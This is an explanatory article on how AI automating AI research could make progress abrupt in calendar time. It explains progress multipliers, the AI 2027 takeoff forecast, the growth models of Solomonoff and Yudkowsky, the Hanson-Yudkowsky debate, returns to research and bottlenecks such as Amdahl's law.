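# Calendar time and effective research time when AI automates AI research

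## What do calendar time and effective research time mean?

Calendar time and effective research time are two measures of how long progress in artificial intelligence takes. Calendar time is ordinary elapsed time, which some writers call wall-clock time. Effective research time measures the progress made in a given period by how many years it would have taken at a stated reference pace. The two measures are equal while research runs at the reference pace, but effective research time passes faster than calendar time once AI systems do enough of the research to speed it up.

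The distinction matters for a common reassurance about advanced AI, that "we will see it coming". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives, on certain assumptions about fully automated research, a pace at which a year of AI progress takes five weeks. At that pace, the warning signs might all appear in the same order as before, with as much research between them. But a government that took a year to pass a law would by then face AI systems about ten years of progress beyond the ones that prompted the law.

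### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier connects the two measures. It is the number of years of reference-pace progress that researchers make per calendar year, so 2x means two years' worth in one. Since it can change from month to month, it is a function of calendar time, $m(t)$, and effective research time is the sum of $m$ over the calendar period in question:

$$E(T) = \int_0^T m(t)\,dt$$

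If a company's research runs at 1x for six months, 2x for the next six and 5x for the six after that, it makes 0.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 4 years of progress in 18 months. The first six months are a third of the calendar time but produce only an eighth of the progress. The first year is two thirds of the calendar time and produces 1.5 of the 4 years. The average multiplier over the 18 months is about 2.7x, although the research never runs at that speed.

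Calendar time is the amount of progress divided by the speedup, so a year's worth of progress takes six months at 2x and a little over ten weeks at 5x.

### Human-only time in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains the reasoning behind that timeline. For each gap between milestones, it estimates the human-only time, which is how long a fixed population of human researchers would need to cross the gap with a fixed supply of chips and no help from the new AI systems. It separately estimates the progress multiplier at the start and end of the gap. A simulation then raises the multiplier exponentially from the first value to the second to calculate the calendar time.

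A multiplier of 5 means that five weeks of work without AI help produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it.

The forecast starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and in many copies. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the whole job. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, leaving no gap. Otherwise, they estimated that closing the gap would take 4 years with only humans doing the research, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10. This estimate combines several cases. Closing the gap would take about two years if engineers only had to build new training environments, about five if those environments needed much more computing power, and also about five if the obstacle was an unsolved scientific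 problem. At a constant 5x speedup, four years of progress would take nearly ten months, and at a constant 25x, about two months. When the speedup rose from 5x to 25x along the way, the simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or just under four months.

The same applies to the later gaps. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is far better than the best human researcher, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

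| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, if there is a gap | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

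The time humans alone would need grows more than twentyfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the calendar time shrinks. These numbers are mostly guesses. The 80% interval around the 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380 years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a disclaimer that the forecast leans heavily on intuitive judgment. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows people which estimate they disagree about. For example, someone might accept the 4 years of human-only work but expect a steady 2x speedup instead of 5x, in which case the gap would take two calendar years.

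### What counts as 1x

A multiplier is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the progress the same project would make without AI help, which they defined with fairly detailed rules. The hypothetical no-AI team may run experiments on AI systems and use them to generate training data, but it may not use them to write code or choose the next experiment. Its size follows OpenBrain's past hiring trend, regardless of the company's actual staffing. Without that rule, if a company laid off researchers whom AI had replaced, its multiplier would rise sharply because the comparison team had shrunk, even though its AI systems had not changed.

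Other people use a named past period as the reference. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes a clause in which OpenAI sets one of its danger thresholds at a generational improvement in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, which is 5x relative to 2024. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared recent progress at the AI company Anthropic with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, instead use the speed of their own scenario as 1x. Their estimate that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the expected pace therefore does not mean that AI progress had slowed relative to the past.

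The multiplier for the same months can therefore differ depending on whether it counts every cause of faster progress or only AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that Anthropic is progressing about 2x as fast as it used to. They attribute a 1.7x speed-up to AI and the rest to other causes.

The choice of reference also determines where diminishing returns enter the calculation. Ideas get harder to find, so a team without AI help would slow down over time. If 1x means whatever pace that team would manage, diminishing returns lengthen the human-only times but aren't included in the multipliers. This is part of why the human-only times in the table grow so much. If 1x means the pace of 2024, a year of effective research time always represents the same amount of progress, and diminishing returns lower the multiplier instead.

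The two are easy to confuse. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the AI 2027 group, corrects a mistake of this kind in the group's earlier forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The old calculation implied that a permanent 2x uplift to software research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. Fixing this and lowering the estimates of early AI help moved the forecast arrival date about two years later. The newer model also renames the "progress multiplier" to "AI software R&D uplift", which is easy to confuse with labour uplift, a different quantity.

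### Labour, software and effective compute

Figures about AI speeding up AI research often count work, which is an input to research. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Like person-years, this figure measures labour. It doesn't show how much an agent's workday is worth, or whether anyone would have done that work without agents.

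Labour uplift, a measure one step closer to progress, is how much more research or engineering work people get done with AI help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "more". (Mythos is an Anthropic model, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's account of its own productivity gains.) Serial uplift of 4x means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having every employee do everything four times faster without them. Parallel uplift of 4x means it would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having four times as many employees without them. Parallel uplift of 4x is worth much less than serial uplift of 4x, because additional employees duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes serial uplift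 of 10x as a bubble around each researcher in which ten days pass for every day outside.

The answer also depends on which tasks are considered. METR (2026) explains that the gain in the value of people's work lies between two quantities that are easier to measure. The time AI saves on the tasks people did before they had it tends to underestimate the gain, while the time it saves on the tasks they do now tends to overestimate it.

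A researcher who used to draw one chart a week might now produce thirty because an AI system draws them almost instantly. Redoing this week's work by hand would take her far longer, so the uplift on her new tasks looks very large. But this overstates her gain, because she would never have drawn thirty charts by hand and most of them are probably worth little. Timing only the tasks she used to do understates it, because it leaves out what she gains by shifting her hours towards work that AI has made faster. Staff surveyed on how much slower their current work would go without AI are estimating the top end of this range.

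Even a perfect measure of labour uplift would exceed the progress multiplier, because labour is only one input to research. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's rough formula makes the pace of software progress proportional to

$$(\text{serial labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

so that four times the labour with the same compute gives $4^{0.55}$, or about 2.15 times the software progress.

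Software is only part of AI progress. Chan and colleagues count better data, algorithms, code and research processes as software advances, and more or better chips as hardware advances. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. This is why most of the discussion concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, without more chips.

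If two thirds of ordinary progress comes from software and one third from scaling up training compute, as Redwood Research assumes, and AI speeds up only the software, then overall progress goes at

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

times its former pace. So 4x labour, 2.15x software progress and 1.75x overall progress can all describe the same company in the same week. The exponents are shaky. Redwood Research considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and those would put the overall figure at about 1.3x or 2.1x.

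Anthropic's safety policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reworded it because readers could take it to mean doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. On Redwood Research's formula, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress by only about 1.3x, and doubling overall progress requires multiplying productivity by about 5.3. The multipliers in the AI 2027 table cover only software progress. If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, their 5x multiplier amounts to 3x overall.

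Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for software that gets more out of each unit. Cotra writes it as a product, so four times the training compute, with software that gets three times as much from each unit, makes twelve times the effective compute. The progress multiplier describes how fast effective compute grows. Because that growth is exponential, the multiplier applies to the exponent. If effective compute normally grows tenfold in a year, a year at 2x brings a hundredfold increase, not twentyfold.

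### Smooth and abrupt

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon of AI models doubled about every seven months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The seven months are calendar time, from a period when AI contributed little to AI research. If each doubling requires seven months of research at 1x, it takes three and a half calendar months at 2x and about six weeks at 5x.

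If some measure of AI systems' ability doubles with every six months of effective research time, the company that ran at 1x, 2x and 5x gets eight doublings from its four years of progress. Ability plotted on a logarithmic scale against effective research time forms a straight line. An observer who checks every six calendar months sees ability grow by a factor of 2, then 4, then 32. Extrapolating from the first check would have predicted an eightfold gain over the 18 months, but the actual gain is 256-fold.

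For an observer like this, progress is smooth when each interval brings roughly as much as she expected from earlier ones, and abrupt when it brings far more. Progress can be abrupt in this sense without a sudden jump if a lot of research happens between two looks, so the length of the interval matters as much as the shape of the curve. A colleague who checked the same company every month would see ability grow by about 12% a month in the first phase, 26% in the second and 78% in the third. He would know within a month or two that the pace had changed again, while the half-yearly observer would find out only after ability had doubled five times.

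## How does steady research progress become abrupt on the calendar?

The company that ran at 1x, 2x and then 5x made even progress per year of research and very uneven progress per calendar year. One line of calculus gives the general rule. Suppose that AI capability, on some measure, depends only on how much research people and AI systems have done, so that it is a smooth function $g$ of effective research time $E$. At calendar time $t$, capability is $g(E(t))$. Effective research time accumulates at the rate $m(t)$, so by the chain rule capability changes on the calendar at the rate

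$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(E(t)) = g'(E(t)) \times m(t)$$

Here $g'$ is the capability that one more year of reference-pace research would add, and $m$ is the progress multiplier. A calendar curve can steepen because either one rises. If researchers find an unusually productive idea, $g'$ rises and the curve steepens against both calendar time and effective research time. If the research only speeds up, $m$ rises, which steepens the calendar curve but leaves the plot against effective research time unchanged.

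How dramatic this looks depends on the shape of $g$, which depends on what people choose to measure. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the strength of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. A multiplier of 5 would make a line like that five times as steep, but still straight. If the measure grows exponentially, as time horizon does, the same multiplier cuts the doubling time to a fifth, and the gap from the old trend soon becomes very large.

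### Three ways the multiplier can rise

Suppose capability doubles with every year of effective research time, and research starts at 1x.

The multiplier might step up once. Suppose a company adopts a coding assistant that speeds up its research from 1x to 4x overnight and never improves after that. Capability now doubles every three months instead of every twelve. On a logarithmic plot, capability follows a straight line that becomes four times steeper at the date of adoption, with no jump in capability itself. A year later, forecasts that extrapolated the old line will be too low by a factor of eight, but once forecasters redraw the line, they can forecast as well as before.

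The multiplier might instead rise on a schedule, for example because investors keep buying the company more computing power regardless of results. If $m$ goes up by 1 every year, the company makes 12 years of progress in four, and straight-line forecasts immediately fall behind. If $m$ rises exponentially, capability grows as the exponential of an exponential. The inventor Ray Kurzweil derives such a curve in the *SingularityisNear Appendix*, where world knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to a stock of computing resources that expands exponentially with the calendar. This growth is extremely fast, but it stays finite at every date and is fairly predictable for anyone who knows the schedule.

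The remaining possibility is that the multiplier depends on capability itself, because AI systems do the research. Then there is no schedule, only a loop:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = m(g(E))$$

If $m$ is proportional to capability, each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research, which halves the calendar time needed for the next doubling. On these numbers, capability goes to infinity after about 1.4 calendar years, even though it doubles only once per year of effective research time.

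### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning from data, published a loop of this kind four decades ago. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. He used two equations:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d(\ln x)}{dt} = Ac$$

The size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines, is $c$, and the computing power that a dollar buys is $x$. Both equal 1 at the start, when everyone in the community is human. The rate of spending on AI machines is $R$, where $R = 1$ means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines with the research capacity of the entire human community.

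In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, how fast computing improves depends on how many researchers are working on it. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with the human community alone, which sets the constant $A$ at $\ln 2 / 4$, or about 0.173. With a community twice as large, the doubling takes two years.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $dx/dc = Ac/R$, so $x = 1 + A(c^2-1)/2R$. Putting that back into the first equation leaves

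$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Because of the $c^2$, doubling the size of an already large community roughly quadruples the amount it grows per year, and for any positive $R$ its size becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date at about 4.62 years for $R = 1$, 11.11 years for $R = 0.1$ and 21.51 years for $R = 0.01$. (Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Cutting the budget a hundredfold, from $R = 1$ to $R = 0.01$, therefore delays the date by only about 17 years.

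Solomonoff's second equation already converts calendar time to effective research time. Integrating it gives $\ln x = A \int c\,dt$, where $\int c\,dt$ is effective research time and $c$ is the multiplier on the human community's pace. Computing power per dollar therefore doubles with every four years of effective research time throughout, and its growth accelerates only in calendar time. With $R = 0.1$, the community nearly doubles in size in about five years and grows almost twelvefold in ten. By then it has done about 27 years of research at the old pace. It does the next 25 years' worth in under eleven months, by which point it is a hundred times its original size.

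He also gave dates. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion. After forty years of falling prices they would cost 100 million, and he began his timeline at that point. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives $R = 0.1$, which means about 11 more years.

He didn't believe in the infinity itself. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which had required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see candidates for the next several orders of magnitude, but beyond those he had only faith based on past performance. He still thought that the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold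 within the 11 years, and that people would then have to absorb in a single year the equivalent of relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, which had all arrived within about a century.

### Doublings per year of thinking

A decade later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reached the same kind of infinity by a shorter route. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, a message about his new web pages, announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reposted its opening lines, which start from the familiar observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Yudkowsky then restates it as every two years of work, and then as every two subjective years of work, meaning years as the researchers themselves experience them. If the researchers are AI systems running on the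 computers they design, then after the first doubling they think twice as fast. The second doubling still takes them two subjective years, but only one calendar year passes. The third takes six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

The sum assumes that the researchers move to faster chips only at the end of each doubling. If their speed rose continuously instead, it would become infinite after about 2.9 years, so even in this idealised case the delay in using each improvement affects the date.

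Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, turned the series into a differential equation. Suppose computing speed is an exponential function of how long people have worked on it. For human researchers, whose brains run at a constant speed, subjective time and calendar time are the same thing, so the historical record fits two hypotheses equally well: speed is exponential in calendar time, or speed is exponential in subjective time. They differ only once the researchers speed up. If $y$ is subjective time and it passes at a rate equal to the speed of the computers, then

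$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^y \quad\text{so}\quad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

which goes to infinity at the calendar date $C$.

The argument holds even if $g$ is not an endless exponential. Yudkowsky also imagined chips stagnating for ten years until a hard-won breakthrough. Researchers running a hundred times as fast as people would still spend ten subjective years stuck, but an outside observer would see a pause of about five weeks, because the speedup shortens stalls by the same factor as periods of progress.

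In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls questioning Kurzweil about a chart that continued Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, well past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the computing power of a brain. Yudkowsky asked why minds running on such computers would still need the usual time to produce the next generation of chips. Kurzweil suggested that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the minds got better at improving them. That would preserve the trend, but Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the two rates to match. He thought the doubling time should depend on the engineers rather than on the calendar. A mind running a million times as fast as a human would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if it still took a year and a half to design a better chip.

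He offered this as a qualitative argument that chips should improve much faster than the old trend if the researchers themselves ran on the chips. He didn't think the real curve would necessarily look anything like a hyperbola.

The argument has a gap, though, because the engineers behind Moore's law weren't a fixed team working at a fixed pace. Yudkowsky notes that Intel invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money in each new generation of chips. A constant team would have taken longer and longer over each doubling, so the series would shrink more slowly than 2, 1, ½, or might not shrink at all. Yudkowsky answers that computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which suggests that each doubling of investment more than doubled computing power. Both quantities can be measured, and researchers have tried to measure their equivalents for AI software in the more recent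 models.

### Whether the feedback lasts

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that such loops usually amount to much. He debated this with Yudkowsky in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools. Sometimes a group of tools improve each other especially quickly, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history have had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

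Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed the public the first computer mouse, along with video conferencing and email. Hanson argued that if mutual improvement were enough for a takeoff, this team should have had one. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In Hanson's view, tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

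Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's loop had been weak. He compared it to a man who buys a single bond, spends the interest every year and believes he has discovered compound interest. The man's income goes up once and then stays flat. To get exponential growth, he has to keep reinvesting the interest. Yudkowsky suggested telling the two situations apart by giving researchers a large gift of what they produce and seeing how much faster they work. If Intel's engineers got computers from ten years in the future, he guessed, the next doubling might take 17 months instead of 18. If the engineers were themselves software running on those computers, six doublings' worth of faster chips would speed up their research 64-fold.

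A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments. He explained that chip designers depend on simulating the physics of their chips, and that with computers from ten years ahead their design cycles might run hundreds of times faster. He conservatively assumed no gain in the manufacturing process. So Yudkowsky probably chose a poor example of a weak loop.

Weak loops also show how hard it is to settle the question from a growth curve. Suppose every doubling of chip speed made chip research 5% faster, starting from a doubling time of 18 months. After ten doublings, about 12 years, research would be only 1.6 times as fast as at the start. Most people would see an ordinary exponential trend running slightly ahead of expectations. The equations would still reach infinity, but only after more than 31 years, and something else would almost certainly have interrupted the trend by then.

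Hanson also objected to the word "recursion". If it means accelerating growth, it's an open question whether AI systems that improve AI would be recursive. If it means factors that help each other grow, many such loops exist without acceleration. He found Yudkowsky's model stark, too, because it left out things that even the simplest economic growth models include. Yudkowsky replied that by recursion he meant specifically taking a function of time, $y = F(t)$, and rewriting it as $dy/dt = F(y)$. The result depends on $F$. If progress used to go as $t^2$, growth under the new equation explodes. If it used to go as the logarithm of $t$, growth doesn't explode, and a process whose current output is flat can get stuck for a very long time.

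Hanson expected economic growth to become much faster. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of his position, in which the world economy, on past trends, probably enters a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries and then doubles every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. He doubted that a small group of AI systems could reach that growth rate by improving themselves while the rest of the world stood still. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had a measurement of the strength of this self-improvement loop.

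In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky explains what such a measurement would be good for, using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. While $k$ was below 1, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little further. When they pulled it far enough to bring $k$ to 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes without levelling off. The physics was the same at 0.9999 as at 1.0001, but the count would eventually level off at the first value and keep growing at the second.

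### Returns to research effort

For AI software, the corresponding number is the returns to research effort, $r$. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) introduces it with a toy model. An AI system that can do all of AI research writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI systems, which together write two papers a month. How long the next doubling takes depends on how many papers it needs.

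| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress holds its pace |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. Progress still accelerates in the bottom row because each time the number of AI systems doubles, the number of papers needed rises by only half. So each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, and the toy model reaches infinity after eight months.

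Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation that does the same job:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, no longer Solomonoff's constant, and $L$ is the effective amount of research labour, which Chan and colleagues call $E$. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of software quality, $A^{-\beta}L^{\lambda}$. Doubling the labour multiplies that rate by $2^\lambda$. Doubling software quality with the same labour divides the rate by $2^\beta$, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas.

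Full automation connects the two variables. If better software means that each AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, a company can run twice as many of them, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. If better software instead means more capable AI researchers, $L$ is proportional to $A$ only if a system of twice the quality does the work of twice as many researchers, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Accepting it, they substitute $L = kA$, and the growth rate becomes

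$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

How the growth rate changes as the software improves depends on the sign of the exponent. If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the growth rate rises. If they are equal, it stays the same, and software quality grows exponentially. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Since $r$ is defined as $\lambda/\beta$, these three outcomes correspond to $r$ above 1, equal to 1 and below 1. The match with Fermi's $k$ isn't exact, because $k = 1$ keeps the number of neutrons constant, while $r = 1$ keeps the growth rate constant.

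Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's models in effect set $\beta$ to zero, since the hundredth doubling takes as much research as the first. Without diminishing returns, the loop always explodes. In Hanson's storms that soon run out, $r$ is below 1 or falls below it once the good ideas are gone. Chan and colleagues point out that even on the most favourable estimates, $r$ must eventually fall below 1, because physical limits constrain how good software can get.

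Progress can be fast at first even if $r$ is below 1. Forethought considers a case where $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly improvement of leading AI systems at the time of writing, including gains from hardware. Progress would slow down in the years after that.

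### Seventeen months to ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues work through an example with $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is about 1.4, so progress accelerates. The difference $\lambda - \beta$, 0.39, determines how quickly it accelerates. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

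For the length of the first doubling they use 4.5 months, an estimate of how quickly software improvements currently double the efficiency of training. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time so far | Software quality at the end |
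| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2x |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8x |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 14.0 months | 32x |
| Seventh | 0.9 months | 16.0 months | 128x |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17.2 months | 512x |

Research is then running at ten times its original pace, so a year's progress takes about five weeks. At the original pace, nine doublings would take 40.5 months. The company completes them in 17 months, an average multiplier of about 2.4x. The average is much lower than the final pace because most of the acceleration comes near the end.

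In terms of the chain rule, software quality doubles with every 4.5 months of effective research time throughout, and the multiplier is $A^{0.39}$.

The size of $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ were both half as large, $r$ would be the same, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last instead of 76%. Reaching ten times the pace would then take about 32 months. So two people who agree on $r$ can still disagree by more than a year about when that will happen.

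The $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, when people usually expect extra researchers to get in each other's way. In an afterword to his paper, Solomonoff similarly suspected that a machine with $n$ times the capacity would do far more than $n$ times as much science, because its parts could share ideas much more fully than people can by talking. But the estimates behind 1.40 come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this growth may explain some of the progress attributed to extra researchers.

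Their example also assumes that research starts at today's pace when full automation arrives. Forethought expects an initial jump, and guesses that the sheer number of AI researchers would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two before any further feedback. All later doubling times scale with the first, so with a first doubling of one month and the same exponents, the tenfold acceleration would take just under four months instead of 17. But it could also take longer than the equation predicts, because the equation leaves out limits on computing power and data and assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, without waiting for a new model to finish training.

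If the table continued, the remaining doublings would all fit into less than two months, and software quality would be infinite within 19 months of the start. Chan and colleagues treat this infinity much as Solomonoff treated his own. Economists have tested equations of this form on growth of a few percent a year. The equations clearly fail near the infinity, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. The 17-month figure may be unreliable too, since it falls less than two months before the infinity.

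None of this requires a sudden breakthrough. Forethought's analysis relies on ordinary improvements in software feeding back into research, with no discontinuous jumps in capability. In the 17-month example, software quality rises continuously from 1 to 512, whichever measure of time is used, and the multiplier rises continuously from 1x to a little over 10x. But software quality takes the first four and a half months to double, and from the middle of the thirteenth month it improves 32-fold in less than five months. By the end, an observer would have to check every two weeks to keep seeing one doubling at a time.

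## What could stop research from speeding up?

In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks. But training a leading AI model from scratch takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). From the third doubling onwards, each doubling would take less time than training one model. The equation behind the example doesn't account for this training time.

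Training time might limit how fast AI research can go. Research might also slow down because each generation of AI systems has to exist before it can help build the next, because large numbers of researchers get in each other's way, or because experiments need more computing power than anyone has.

### Steps that take a fixed time

Suppose a company spends three months developing new methods and then three months training a model that uses them, so it finishes a model every six months. If AI systems make the development work ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 3.3 months. Even if they make it infinitely fast, the cycle only shrinks by half, to three months, because the training run takes as long as before.

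This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a fraction $f$ of a job goes $S$ times as fast, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/S}$$

times as fast. However large $S$ becomes, the result stays below $1/(1-f)$. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to scientific research. Speeding up 40% of the work by a factor of 90 makes the whole only about 65% faster.

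Amdahl's law matters most for very large speedups. In the AI 2027 forecast, the progress multiplier eventually reaches 2,000x. That would require the steps that AI leaves at their old speed to make up no more than one part in 2,000 of the original work, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises this objection and lists less glamorous parts of AI research, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. A related exchange, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives an example in which an AI system is vastly better than people at 150 research activities, moderately better at 40 more, and not much better at the remaining ten. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

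Kokotajlo and Lifland had already considered the objection. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, Amdahl's law seems to limit progress to twice its original speed. But an AI system that chose much better experiments could exceed that limit, because researchers would learn more from each one. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* answers that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI systems will probably acquire long after they can run experiments, and that not every bottleneck has such a workaround.

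A follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, partly retracts the essay's objection, which was based on a misunderstanding of what the forecast means by a "superhuman AI researcher". In the forecast, that system does the whole job, including the dull parts, so few tasks remain at human speed once it exists. The objection therefore applies better to the forecast's estimates of how long it would take to build such a system.

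#### Moving the budget

Amdahl's law also assumes that nobody reorganises the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can move its budget between tasks. The model combines the tasks through an average, and the type of average determines how strong the bottlenecks are. With a harmonic mean, which Amdahl's law uses, the slowest tasks dominate.

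Jones considers a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on machines and other non-labour inputs. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5x. But the laboratory would also no longer need to spend money on those tasks, and could move that third of its budget to the remaining ones. This would give another 1.5x, or 2.25x in total.

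That is still a small gain from infinite intelligence. The laboratory would gain much more if AI also took over tasks that people do now. If infinitely good AI took over a quarter of those tasks, the limit would rise to 4x, and if it took over 90% of them, the limit would rise to 225x. To reach 10x, even infinitely good AI would have to take over about half of them.

As evidence for strong bottlenecks, Jones cites his earlier study, which estimated their strength in hundreds of fields and found the median close to the harmonic mean. He also notes that his computer takes about a minute to do the calculation for a large regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved nearly as much. He expects superhuman AI to help most in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. AI research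 is partly like this, but it also requires training runs, which a company can't replace by using its savings to hire more people.

#### Ways around the training run

The company with the six-month cycle could instead keep its schedule and put more research into each model. If its researchers work ten times as fast, they do thirty months' worth of research in three months. The company still finishes two models a year, but each includes ten times as much new research as before. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed amount of work, and this company has increased the amount. However, the researchers have to do all thirty months' worth with the old model's help, without finding out how their ideas perform in a full-sized new one.

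Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running a model can also improve it after training, within days. Forethought thinks these gains might allow very fast acceleration without any retraining, but it leaves them out of its calculations and doesn't estimate their size.

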